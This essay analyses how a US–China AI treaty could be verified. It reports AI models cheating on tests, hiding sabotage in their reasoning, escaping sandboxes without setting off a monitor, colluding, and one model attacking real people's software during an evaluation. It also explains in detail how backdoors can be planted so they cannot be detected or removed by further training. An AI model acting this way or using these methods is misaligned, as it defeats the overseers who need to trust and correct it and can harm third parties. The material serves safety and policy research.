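| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and a second AI that writes passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
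| Conversation, and a second AI that prompts the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, and a second AI that writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, and summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Conversation, and a version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

Access to the model's internals helped less than good prompts did. On the easiest group of models, interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models that had learned from conversations and had only the milder training against confession, they made almost no difference. This is mildly good news for a treaty, because a government would much rather let a rival's inspector talk to its model than see its weights. But the best tools depend on making the model continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation. An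 ordinary chat window does not allow this, so the treaty would have to guarantee that kind of access.

Audit success depended heavily on how the model was trained. Across all the tools, audits succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. The rate fell to 22.2 percent on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On those models, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A small research team achieved this with standard methods. A government could put far more effort into concealment, and an inspector would not get to choose how the government trained its model.

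One planted behaviour resembles a loyalty with a trigger. The model praised the work of Anthropic's researchers without exception and treated everyone else normally. Conversation alone rarely exposed this, and no interpretability tool helped. But when the second AI got the model to write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor followed up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. The trigger appeared in these messages because it was so common in the training conversations. A password that appeared in only a few training examples might never be found this way.

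The experiment doesn't measure false alarms, because every model had something to hide and the researchers told the auditor so. On the hardest models, more than three quarters of the auditor's guesses were wrong. An auditor working under those instructions would also produce ten guesses about a model with nothing to hide, and a treaty commission would have to investigate them. Steering was even worse, because models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

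Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best current models, and a stronger auditor should do better. When one model's secret was that it cheated on programming tests, a tool showed the auditor features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor still asked general questions about puzzles. A more capable model is less likely to make that kind of mistake. But the planted secrets may also have been unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas goals that develop over a whole training run might leave more diffuse traces.

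### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests assume that a model acts in the test as it would elsewhere. This is doubtful for the newest models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment, done in a couple of days, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated 34 percent of the time. The rate fell to 7 percent when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent.

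Models also suspect tests without any hint. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Anthropic's own audits, which used interpretability tools, found that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic gives little idea of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

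A model's belief that it is in a test does not reliably excuse bad behaviour. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Test awareness also makes good results harder to interpret. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's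 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A model could recognise a treaty inspection more easily than most tests, because the inspection would take place in a sealed room with agreed tasks in an agreed format. The owner could train in a backdoor that makes the model behave differently under those conditions. Inspectors could make their tasks harder to spot by building them from records of the model's ordinary work, which Cankaya's design requires the inspected state to keep. The owner would then have fewer patterns to train the model to recognise, though it would know its own records better than the inspectors did.

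### Reasoning that is harder to read

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it has been one of the more useful ways to catch them misbehaving. In one set of tests, AISI gave Claude models a work history that already included reasoning about sabotage, to see whether they would continue it. In 65 percent of the cases where the model Mythos Preview did continue, it reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless. For two other Claude models, the figure was 5 to 8 percent. An inspector who read only Mythos Preview's finished work would often have missed the sabotage.

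Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that the opportunity to monitor a model's chain of thought might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. In December 2026 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported AISI's measurements of monitorability, roughly how easily an overseer can catch a system doing something undesirable. Many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

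凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI doesn't know how often models do this in ordinary use. The ability itself matters to an inspector, because a model's owner could tell it to leave a subject out.

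AISI also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, but the model still refused in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of the total. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, scored 32 percent on the same measure. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI concludes that monitoring still works well when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

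The decline will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links it to ordinary progress in training. After the first stage of training, models that predict text better can also work out more without writing it down. Later training, by trial and error or on text that other models wrote, can increase their control over what they write. These two abilities are imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI's researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale.

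A treaty could address the cause by requiring both sides to build models that reason in readable text. Developers have little reason to do this alone, because it may reduce performance. In AI 2027, Agent-4 speeds up AI research 70-fold, but its readable replacement manages only 20-fold. If both countries accepted the same handicap, neither would fall behind. Readable reasoning would also help against secret loyalties. In the story, it makes a disloyal model much harder to disguise, because a check that exposes misaligned thoughts also exposes hidden loyalties. The treaty would work only while models still needed to write down the thoughts that matter, and GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that this need is shrinking.

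### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Better auditors will find more backdoors, but there is a theoretical limit to what they can detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect. In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a program for approving loans. The program passes every accuracy test, but the firm can tell paying customers how to change a few digits of an application to guarantee approval.

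Goldwasser and colleagues define an undetectable backdoor by comparing two training procedures. The honest procedure produces a classifier h, which sorts inputs into two classes. The dishonest procedure produces a classifier h′ and a secret key that lets anyone who has it turn an input x into a very similar input x′ for which h′ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish h′ from h. They consider inspectors who can only query the model and inspectors who can also see its weights and training data.

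"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a way to hide a backdoor from inspectors who can only query the model. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature checker to the network, which treats part of each input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker sets the output. Otherwise the model behaves exactly as before. To find an input on which the original and altered models differ, an inspector would have to forge a signature. As a rough guide, if that meant guessing a 128-bit secret, a billion guesses a second for a billion years would cover about one ten-trillionth of the possibilities.

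This signature-based backdoor works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Even an inspector with the weights can't find an input that triggers it. But Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature checker, so the inspector might notice a part of the network that doesn't belong. That might be enough for a treaty, because an unexplained signature checker in a declared model would justify an inquiry.

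A second construction hides the backdoor even from inspectors who have the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network that computes a weighted sum of many cosine waves of its input and answers yes or no according to the sum's sign. Honest trainers choose the direction and frequency of each wave at random. The dishonest trainer draws them from a distribution that looks random but contains a faint regular pattern along one secret direction. Adding the secret to an input shifts every wave by about half a turn. Because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, each term changes sign, so the sum does too and the answer flips. An inspector would have to solve problems about high-dimensional lattices (grids of points) to notice the pattern, and cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems for encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

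These assumptions are unproved, though much of modern cryptography depends on similar ones. The second result also covers only small networks with one hidden layer, not language models with billions of weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that real networks go through. A careless cheat could still be caught, because the theorem shows only that some backdoors can be made undetectable.

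Goldwasser and colleagues show that a model's owner can prevent inspectors from using further training to remove a backdoor they haven't found. The owner can rebuild any network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers and ordinary further training doesn't change it at all. The same method would stop inspectors from bringing out a hidden skill by training the model on the banned task, but they would notice that no amount of training had any effect.

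Another defence averages the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input, so that a small trigger has little effect. An owner who knows the size of the alterations can use a larger trigger. The defence suits a customer, such as the bank, that is protecting itself from a dishonest supplier. But in a treaty the suspect owns and runs the model, so the averaging would have to take place on monitored equipment that the owner couldn't switch off.

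Prevention is more promising. The second construction tampers only with the random numbers at the start of training, so inspectors could supply those numbers, or both states could generate them together. The owner could then prove that it ran the agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this works only if the trainer provides nothing but computing power, and that a trainer who also provides the expertise is considerably harder to check. An inspected state is the harder case, because it chooses its own methods and data. It also couldn't yet prove that it had followed the procedure, because inspectors can't verify large training runs.

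### A tool that is wrong only once

In the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-5 builds a fake tool that is the hardest case for this kind of inspection. According to a footnote, the tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are benign. People who suspect a trick sound like conspiracy theorists because all the evidence anyone can collect supports the tool.

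Ordinary testing can't expose a tool that has been sabotaged to recognise one particular model and give false results for it. Suppose inspectors try a tool on 300 models with known secrets and it makes no mistakes. They can then be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent, but only for models like those 300. The sabotaged tool would pass all 300 tests and all 56 of the AuditBench audits. A tool could also fail without sabotage. If it learned from planted secrets, it could work perfectly on them and fail on a model whose goals developed in some other way.

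Inspectors would do better to test the tool on the inspected state's own model. They could plant a different known behaviour in each of several copies, mix these with untouched copies and run the tool on all of them without saying which is which. A tool that reported "benign" whenever it recognised the model would miss every planted behaviour. The test would require the weights and a good deal of computing power inside the sealed room, and the inspected state would have to let a rival retrain copies of its best model.

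A clever enough tool could still report the planted behaviours and omit the original one. To rule that out, inspectors would need a tool whose workings people understand, or one built by someone with no stake in the answer. OpenBrain has neither by that point in the story. Its staff can read Agent-5's code but can't understand it, a model several generations older does most of the monitoring, and Agent-4, the only model close to Agent-5 in ability, is colluding with it.

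## Lie detection for officials and scientists

A covert project needs engineers, accountants, people to arrange the electricity and at least a few officials to approve the money, so some people in a cheating state know that it is cheating. The proposal is for each side to put agreed questions to the other's officials and scientists, and for an AI to judge whether they are lying. If this worked, a single answer could reveal a data centre that satellites had missed.

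Both AI 2027 and AI 2040 include lie detection for officials and scientists. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that earlier lie detectors were "complete security theater", which gives reluctant politicians a respectable reason to object.

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states go to war mainly because they have private information about their strength and resolve, which they are tempted to misrepresent, and because they can't bind themselves to keep a bargain later. Some writers on AI and war hope that a lie detector would not only help detect treaty violations but also show that leaders intend to keep the treaties they sign.

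Lie detection would help much more with private information than with commitment. A leader who sincerely means to comply in 2029 may change her mind in 2031 or lose office, and no test in 2029 can reveal a decision that nobody has made yet. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, raised a similar objection to testing job applicants, because examiners have to infer future conduct from answers about the past. Repeating the questions every few months would help, because officials who had since begun to cheat would have to lie about it. Repeated testing raises the chance of catching a violation (p in the deterrence condition), but it doesn't make a promise binding.

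### What the instruments measure

A polygraph records heart rate, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) and other bodily changes while an examiner asks questions. AI systems mostly use ordinary video and sound. They track facial muscles, gaze direction, head and hand movements, the pitch and speed of the voice, and the words themselves. *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) summarises older findings about what such systems might pick up. On average, liars give fewer details, correct themselves less often, sound tenser, press their lips together more and smile less genuinely.

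Brain activity is the least developed source. Bag-of-Lies, a dataset that researchers use to train lie detectors, includes recordings of the brain's electrical activity from a 13-channel headset. In 2003 the National Research Council thought brain measurements had good potential in theory but could not tell whether they would ever reveal lies in real time.

None of these signals is unique to lying. Honest people can also fear being taken for liars. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may respond to a polygraph as liars are expected to when others believe they are guilty. An honest official from an accused state is in that position.

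Signs of mental effort have the same weakness. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) describes a theory that lying takes more effort than telling the truth and so leaves traces. But liars can reduce the effort by rehearsing or keeping the story simple, and an honest scientist may struggle to recall how many chips a laboratory had three years ago, or to answer without revealing an unrelated secret.

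### The polygraph's record

The National Research Council used 57 studies to estimate the polygraph's accuracy and found a median accuracy index of 0.86 in controlled tests. The index is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more suspicious on the test than a randomly chosen honest person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The council thought that even this overstated how well polygraphs work in practice. All 57 studies concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes in which the volunteers had little to lose. Polygraph examiners argue that people with more at stake are easier to catch, but the council found no convincing evidence of this. Lin and colleagues, however, cite research in which some visible signs of lying grew stronger when the liar was more motivated. We can't tell from either source how well lie detection would work on a physicist who risks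 prison for telling the truth.

The council also worked through an example with 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph test somewhat more accurate than the evidence supports. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they set it so that only 39 loyal employees fail, eight of the ten spies pass. The same problem arises in medical screening, but doctors usually have a more accurate second test for anyone who fails the first, and there is no such test to follow a polygraph. The council therefore advised that a failed test should at most start an investigation.

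A lie detector may still deter people who believe in it from lying. The National Research Council found no evidence that polygraphs draw more confessions than an inert machine that the subject believes is a polygraph. An AI lie detector might scare some scientists into telling the truth before the technology works. But a government that could test the device would soon learn how weak it was, and could tell its scientists. The council worried more about the officials who rely on the results, who might trust a passed test too much and relax other precautions. For example, a treaty commission might cut back on inspections because ten ministers had passed.

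### AI lie detectors in 2025 and 2026

People who try to spot lies unaided are right about 54 percent of the time. Miah and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model now well out of date, the transcripts of 121 clips from real trials. Given a few labelled examples, the model classified about 80 percent of them correctly. On 320 laboratory videos, in which people spoke truthfully or falsely about someone they liked or disliked, it classified only 56 percent correctly.

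The courtroom figure is less informative than the defendants' high stakes make it seem, because nobody knows for certain which of them lied. The dataset counts a statement as a lie if the trial ended in a guilty verdict, so a program that had learned what persuades juries would score well. The 121 clips also come from only 56 speakers and include famous cases such as the trial of Jodi Arias, and GPT-4o's training data may include the outcomes of some of them.

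An AI treaty inspector would have to judge people unlike those in its training data. Lin and colleagues examined this problem in a contest where 21 teams trained systems on courtroom and laboratory recordings, then tested them on unfamiliar data. The best team reached 62.4 percent accuracy. *SVC 2026* (2026), which reports on the following year's contest, concludes that adapting to new settings remains difficult.

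Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepGPT*, trained a model to write down the visual and vocal cues behind each verdict so that a person can check them. When they trained and tested it on different clips from the same collection, it was right 73 percent of the time on a game show collection and between 61 and 63 percent on two laboratory collections. When they trained it on two of the collections and tested it on the third, its average accuracy was 60 percent.

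One dataset contains 1,695 clips from American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of *To Tell the Truth*, a television show in which one contestant and two impostors all claim to be the same person. A lie-detection model was right 62.6 percent of the time when trained and tested on clips from the same country, and 57.7 percent of the time when trained on one country and tested on another. Two thirds of the clips show impostors, so a program that answered "lie" every time would score about 67 percent on test clips with the same mix. The clips average less than four seconds, and a longer treaty interview might give the model more evidence. Still, lie detection under a treaty between the United States and China would depend on the same kind of transfer from one culture to another.

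General-purpose chatbots have done no better. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 experiments in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people were telling the truth. It was most accurate, at 57.7 percent, when people talked about their feelings towards friends. The more than 19,000 AI participants reported by Michigan State University (2025) were personas adopted by that one model, not independent judges. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that several advanced models of the time, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, recognised true statements well and lies poorly. An inspector with that bias would rarely accuse an innocent state but would also clear most states that cheated.

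All these models are far behind today's. A newer one would probably interpret a transcript better, but it could not extract information that the recording doesn't contain. None of these studies tested people hiding a state secret. Such a test would be hard to build because the researchers would need to know the secret to check the answers.

### Ten people who would have to know

These studies score one person at a time, but a treaty commission wants to judge a whole state, which can be easier. Suppose the inspecting state questions ten people who would all have to know about any covert project, and opens an inquiry if at least five fail. In the council's more sensitive setting, 80 percent of liars and 16 percent of honest people fail the polygraph. A cheating state would then trigger an inquiry about 99 percent of the time, and an innocent one about 1 percent of the time.

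With a detector that is right 60 percent of the time for both liars and honest people, the same rule would catch 83 percent of cheating states and wrongly flag 37 percent of innocent ones. Inspectors would need to question about 100 well-informed people to bring both error rates below 3 percent.

The calculation assumes that each person's result is independent of the others, which is unlikely, since the same accusation may frighten all ten honest ministers, or the same coach may have trained all ten liars. It also assumes that the inspecting state can find ten people who must know about a violation, though a cheating state will try to keep that knowledge from anyone likely to be questioned.

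### Honest answers that are wrong

Even a perfect lie detector shows only whether people believe what they say. An official who has never heard of a secret data centre can sincerely deny that it exists. A government could hide a project from its foreign minister and treaty delegation, then offer them for questioning, confident that they would pass.

The treaty could make this harder by letting the inspecting state choose whom to question, including people outside the government's inner circle, such as electrical engineers and the staff who buy chips. Inspectors could also ask officials whether anyone had told them not to look into a particular budget or site. That question would be hard for a minister who had deliberately avoided finding out, but not for one whose staff had never raised the matter.

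Officials may also pass a lie detector test because they believe a false account. A government could tell the staff of a secret training run that they were working on weather forecasts, and the staff would repeat this sincerely. AI could make such deception easier if it wrote the reports officials relied on. In AI 2027, China's leaders believe their own AI's description of a decoy treaty, so they would pass any test about the agreement's real purpose.

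### Trained liars

The National Research Council concluded that people can deliberately alter every signal a polygraph measures, and that in some laboratory conditions this lets liars pass. It could not determine whether this would also work against an examiner trained to look for it. It expected the greatest danger from serious offenders with the motive and resources to practise. A government hiding a treaty violation would also have both.

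A government with its own copy of the detector could spend months training its officials to pass. It could also skip the training and select people who happen to pass. If the detector misses one liar in five, a government that tests 50 informed people should find about ten who pass once, and repeated tests would identify those who pass consistently. Keeping the detector secret would prevent this, but the inspected state would be unlikely to let a machine it had never examined test its officials.

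### Questions that people can answer

In its review of security screening, the council gave the example of asking employees whether they had ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Two people who had made the same minor slip might understand this question differently and react differently. Some would think a true answer was a lie, and others would think a false answer was true.

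The question "Is your country violating the treaty?" has the same fault. An engineer who made a training method slightly more efficient might not know whether that counted as forbidden research. A better question would be "Since January, have you worked in a building with more than 1,000 AI chips that is not on this list?" Such questions also fit the council's evidence better, because polygraph research of acceptable quality covers specific incidents and can't support general screening.

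Inspectors need a specific suspicion before they can ask a specific question, and other methods can supply one. If an AI searching satellite images flagged a warehouse, for example, inspectors could ask the building's owner and the local grid operator what it was for. A lie detector would then help them sort through a list of suspected sites.

An AI could also look for lies by comparing what people say, without relying on bodily signs. Inspectors could question 20 scientists separately about the same month's work, and the AI could look for contradictions among their answers, travel records and electricity bills. This would use abilities that language models already have. However, honest people misremember, a well-organised project would rehearse a common story, and detailed answers reveal far more information than a yes or no.

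### When a state refuses

In AI 2040, refusing the test looks suspicious. How much a refusal reveals depends on how often innocent governments also refuse. Suppose the inspecting state thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is cheating, and that a cheating government would always refuse. A refusal raises that estimate to only 18 percent if half of innocent governments would also refuse, but to 69 percent if only one in twenty would.

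Innocent leaders have many reasons to refuse lie detection. A device that can show whether a president is hiding a data centre can also reveal whether she is bluffing about defending an ally or lied to voters about a scandal. Scientists may also object, and the council warned that polygraph screening could drive away people with rare skills.

The treaty could reduce these fears by fixing the questions in advance, keeping the recordings inside a sealed room and releasing only the verdicts. If both governments had accepted this at the start, an innocent one would have little excuse for backing out, so refusal would be much stronger evidence of cheating and probably a breach in itself. The hard part would then be getting both leaders to sign at the moment when they trust each other least.

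A lie detector that worked from face and voice would make it harder for leaders to refuse testing. They often appear on video, and a rival could run its detector on a press conference without their consent. Leaders might then speak in public less, or have software alter their voices. They could still refuse a detector that required a headset, because it would need their cooperation.

### What the 70 percent estimate covers

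A reviewer of AI 2040 gave lie detection about a 70 percent chance of becoming reliable in time. The reviewer was judging how hopeful the scenario is overall, which depends on lie detection for both AI models and people, and was not estimating the chance that lie detection will verify a treaty. The reviewer gives no separate figure for people, does not define "in time" and offers no calculation. If the 70 percent requires both kinds to work, the chance for people alone must be at least as high.

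The need for political consent lowers the figure further. Someone who agrees with the 70 percent estimate and sees an even chance that both governments would accept a reliable detector should put the chance of a working treaty role at 35 percent.

The studies of 2025 and 2026 give little support for the 70 percent figure for people, so the case for it rests on future research by AIs. The council thought that more investment in the polygraph would bring only modest gains, because the signals themselves are ambiguous. Faster research on the same signals would run into the same limit, so optimism depends on AIs finding a better signal, perhaps in the brain.

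## A jointly built AI that inspects and enforces

A joint enforcer is an AI that rival states build together to uphold a treaty. The states give it some of their own power, such as control over their chips or weapons. It can then act on its own findings without asking either side, by stopping a forbidden training run or disabling the weapons of a state that attacks. An AI that only inspects, by searching satellite images, auditing a data centre, testing a model or judging an interview, reports its findings to a government, which decides how to respond.

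An AI that enforces the treaty makes the threat of punishment more credible. In the most dangerous version of Gan's pause, a follower can cheat early on because the leader would rather keep waiting than retaliate by racing. If the AI switches off the cheat's chips, the leader doesn't have to make that choice. The drawback is that a false alarm closes an innocent data centre, instead of just sending people there as it would if the AI only inspected. The AI should therefore respond to a suspected breach first with something it can undo, such as pausing a training run.

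### Why states can't bind themselves

War destroys things both sides value, so both would nearly always do better with some peaceful division. In Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), one reason rational states fight anyway is private information, which lie detectors might reduce. The other is the commitment problem: a state can't bind itself to keep a bargain after it becomes strong enough to break it.

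Suppose a declining state and a rising one dispute something worth 100 in each of two years. A war in the first year settles who owns it for both years and costs each side 10. The declining state would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war in the first year, but only a 20 percent chance in the second.

| What happens | Declining state gets | Rising state gets |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first year | 130 | 50 |
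| A 70–30 split in both years, if the promise holds | 140 | 60 |
| The rising state gives up everything in the first year, then uses its new strength | 110 | 90 |

Both states prefer the 70–30 split to war. But in the second year, a war would be worth 70 to the rising state and the split would give it only 30, so it would break its promise. The declining state foresees this. Even if its rival hands over everything in the first year, the declining state can count on only 10 in the second, the value to it of a war it would probably lose. It expects at most 110 from peace over the two years and 130 from war, so it attacks.

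Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power can create commitment problems that lead to preventive war, pre-emptive war or war over something that affects later bargaining. AI could produce such a shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence.

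A rising state could also reassure its rival by agreeing to gain less power. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why states don't always do this, given that they have created demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes to avoid wars. In the example, if the rising state held back enough to leave its rival slightly more than a 40 percent chance of winning next year, the declining state would prefer peace, and the rising state would get nearly 70 instead of 50. A treaty limiting AI is a bargain of this kind. If ordinary inspection can show that each side is holding back, the rivals don't need a joint enforcer.

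### The argument for a shared enforcer

*Freeing Thucydides*, a short and openly speculative essay from July 2026, argues from four premises that AI could be the enforcer that states lack. Its title refers to the Thucydides trap, in which a rising power and a declining one fall into war.

1. States fight because they can't bind their future selves.
2. An enforcer that both sides trusted, able to punish cheating and to check private information safely, would remove this cause.
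3. AIs could build one by training a joint successor, inspecting each other's weights or holding weights in joint custody.
4. Leaders who already rely on AIs would accept it.

The first premise has good theoretical support, but a commenter on a related proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, doubted that states lack the means to commit themselves. The commenter thinks states could already promise nuclear retaliation against anyone who breaks an agreement, but hold back because they don't know what they want to commit to. This objection is weaker for a treaty on AI, since two governments might both want to prevent a decisive lead and doubt only that the other would comply. It is stronger for a general peace, because an enforcer would need to know what to do if China invaded Taiwan, and Washington has deliberately left its own response vague.

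The second premise draws on life within countries, where people can sign contracts with strangers because the state punishes whoever breaks them. *Freeing Thucydides* notes that some states have built such an authority over themselves, as the American states did when they gave military power to a federal government. But eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, and the federal government kept them only by winning a civil war. An enforcer over great powers would have to be strong enough to win such a war or make starting one pointless.

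The AI would also have to be ready before the shift in power that makes it necessary. *Freeing Thucydides* concedes that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but expects the higher stakes to push states into negotiating. A commenter on the essay thought it just as likely that each side would find the risk of losing intolerable until the situation "ends in fire". The two-year example partly supports the commenter, because a larger shift makes the declining state more willing to attack, and the urgency doesn't make its rival's promises more believable.

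### Training, inspecting and keeping it together

The two states would agree on the enforcer's written instructions, data and code. Each could then run the whole training on its own machines, starting from the same random numbers, and compare hashes of the weights along the way. Inspectors can't yet verify a rival's large training run, but a joint run would be easier to verify because neither side has to hide how the model is trained and both can repeat every step. Running the training twice would double the cost, and both sides would need hardware and software that round numbers identically. Generating the random numbers together would also rule out the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, which is hidden in those numbers.

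Matching weights prove only that both sides used the same training procedure. A saboteur could corrupt that procedure by hiding something in the training text, which is too long for people to read, or by recommending a method that gives the model different goals from the ones in its instructions. Inspecting each other's weights would help somewhat. But *Freeing Thucydides* accepts that weights alone don't show how a model will behave, that someone could subtly sabotage a joint successor, and that every means of verification needs verifying too.

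Joint custody protects the model after training. One state could hold a list of random numbers and the other the weights minus those numbers. Adding the lists together recovers the weights, but neither list reveals anything alone, so neither state could secretly copy or retrain the model. But running the enforcer requires combining the lists inside a machine on some country's territory. Guards from both states could watch the machine. A state ready to break the treaty openly could still seize the building, though its rival would know at once.

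Conflicting goals are a smaller obstacle. *Freeing Thucydides* argues that even AIs with incompatible aims would prefer a lottery, with odds weighted by their strength, to a destructive fight, unless each saw the other's losses as good in themselves. But the lottery needs an existing enforcer to make the loser accept the result, so it can't help create one.

The essay answers the remaining doubts by arguing that verification needs only to be good enough, not perfect, and that governments have signed useful treaties without ever reading each other's minds. This is a reasonable answer to sabotage by a rival government, because each side's experts have strong reason to look for it, but a poor one if the experts are AIs and are themselves the saboteurs. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects information failures between AIs and people to be especially likely, because AI capabilities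 are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and AIs and people analyse information differently. Goldstein is writing about war between them, but a government trying to understand a deal that its AIs had drafted would face the same difficulties.

### Why a leader might say yes

*Freeing Thucydides* argues that leaders would already be used to relying on AI by the time they handed power to a jointly built enforcer. AIs would by then run much of the army and the economy, and AIs that the leader already trusted would negotiate the deal and explain its merits. The essay suggests that the enforcer might not need to be superhuman, and that a billion "saintly human-level AIs" could be enough. Leaders would not need complete trust, since the deal only has to be better than war or defeat.

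Leaders would be most willing to accept a doubtful AI enforcer in a crisis, when engineers have the least time to check it. Suppose a leader values a treaty with an honest enforcer at 60, a treaty with a treacherous one at 0, and no treaty at 40. The leader should accept only if the chance that the enforcer is honest exceeds two thirds. If a crisis lowers the value of having no treaty to 15, a chance above one quarter is enough to justify accepting.

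Some leaders might refuse anyway. Another commenter on the night-watchman proposal doubted that any major nation would give up the option of invading as a last resort, even to prevent a rogue superintelligence. A treaty limited to AI would require less, because each government would keep its army and give the enforcer control only over chips.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that each state keep its own AI agents, which would carry out orders as usual but refuse any that breached a named treaty. This is more modest than creating an authority over both states. Only the states would have legal duties under the treaty. The treaty would act as a built-in limit on the agents, similar to the written constitutions that AI companies already train models to follow.

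Before acting, an agent would check whether its goal or plan might break the treaty. It would identify the plausible readings of the relevant clause, consult a treaty tribunal's rulings if the clause was unclear, and refuse if the risk of a breach was above an agreed level. AI can already do some of this work. Judges at the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students, gave anonymous AI-written submissions average to superior scores, although they found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. But *Treaty-Following AI* considers current agents too brittle for the role.

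The proposal would partly replace a safeguard that automation weakens. People who work on a covert project may refuse to continue, talk to a journalist or fail a lie detector test, but a project run by AI agents employs few people. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did. If a state's AI agents followed the treaty, officials who wanted to violate it would have to find people willing to do the forbidden work or build other agents in secret.

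Treaty-following agents gather no evidence, but the other side no longer has to monitor the orders officials give, because an illegal order would fail. It must instead verify that every agent in service follows the treaty, that no update has removed the restriction, and that no unrestricted agents are running in hidden data centres or under a private company's name. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests comparing the weights in use with an approved version, checking the training data and looking for electricity use that an agent's visible reasoning doesn't explain. Agents might also have to connect to a certified server, which would compare a random sample of their legal judgements with those of a third party's AI. Most of this requires inspectors or their instruments inside the rival's data centres, so the scheme still depends on the inspections it is meant to make less intrusive.

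Agents can also break a treaty while reasoning about what it allows. An agent that has learned to please its owner may choose the most convenient reading of a clause. A team of agents can split a violation into parts, so that one orders chips, another prepares data and a third starts the training, and each concludes that its own part is legal. An agent that is good enough at legal reasoning could justify almost anything in terms that human lawyers couldn't fault.

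### Who can halt AI development, and who can stop the halter

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes giving worldwide power to a single artificial superintelligence (ASI) whose only job would be to keep the peace. It assumes that researchers have largely solved alignment. The AI would stop invasions and large bioterrorist attacks. It would also block, or closely audit, any training run that might produce a competitor. If a state prepared to invade a neighbour, the AI would warn it that the attack would fail. If the state went ahead, the AI would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. The major powers would agree on these duties in writing, and would need enough transparency to rule out a backdoor.

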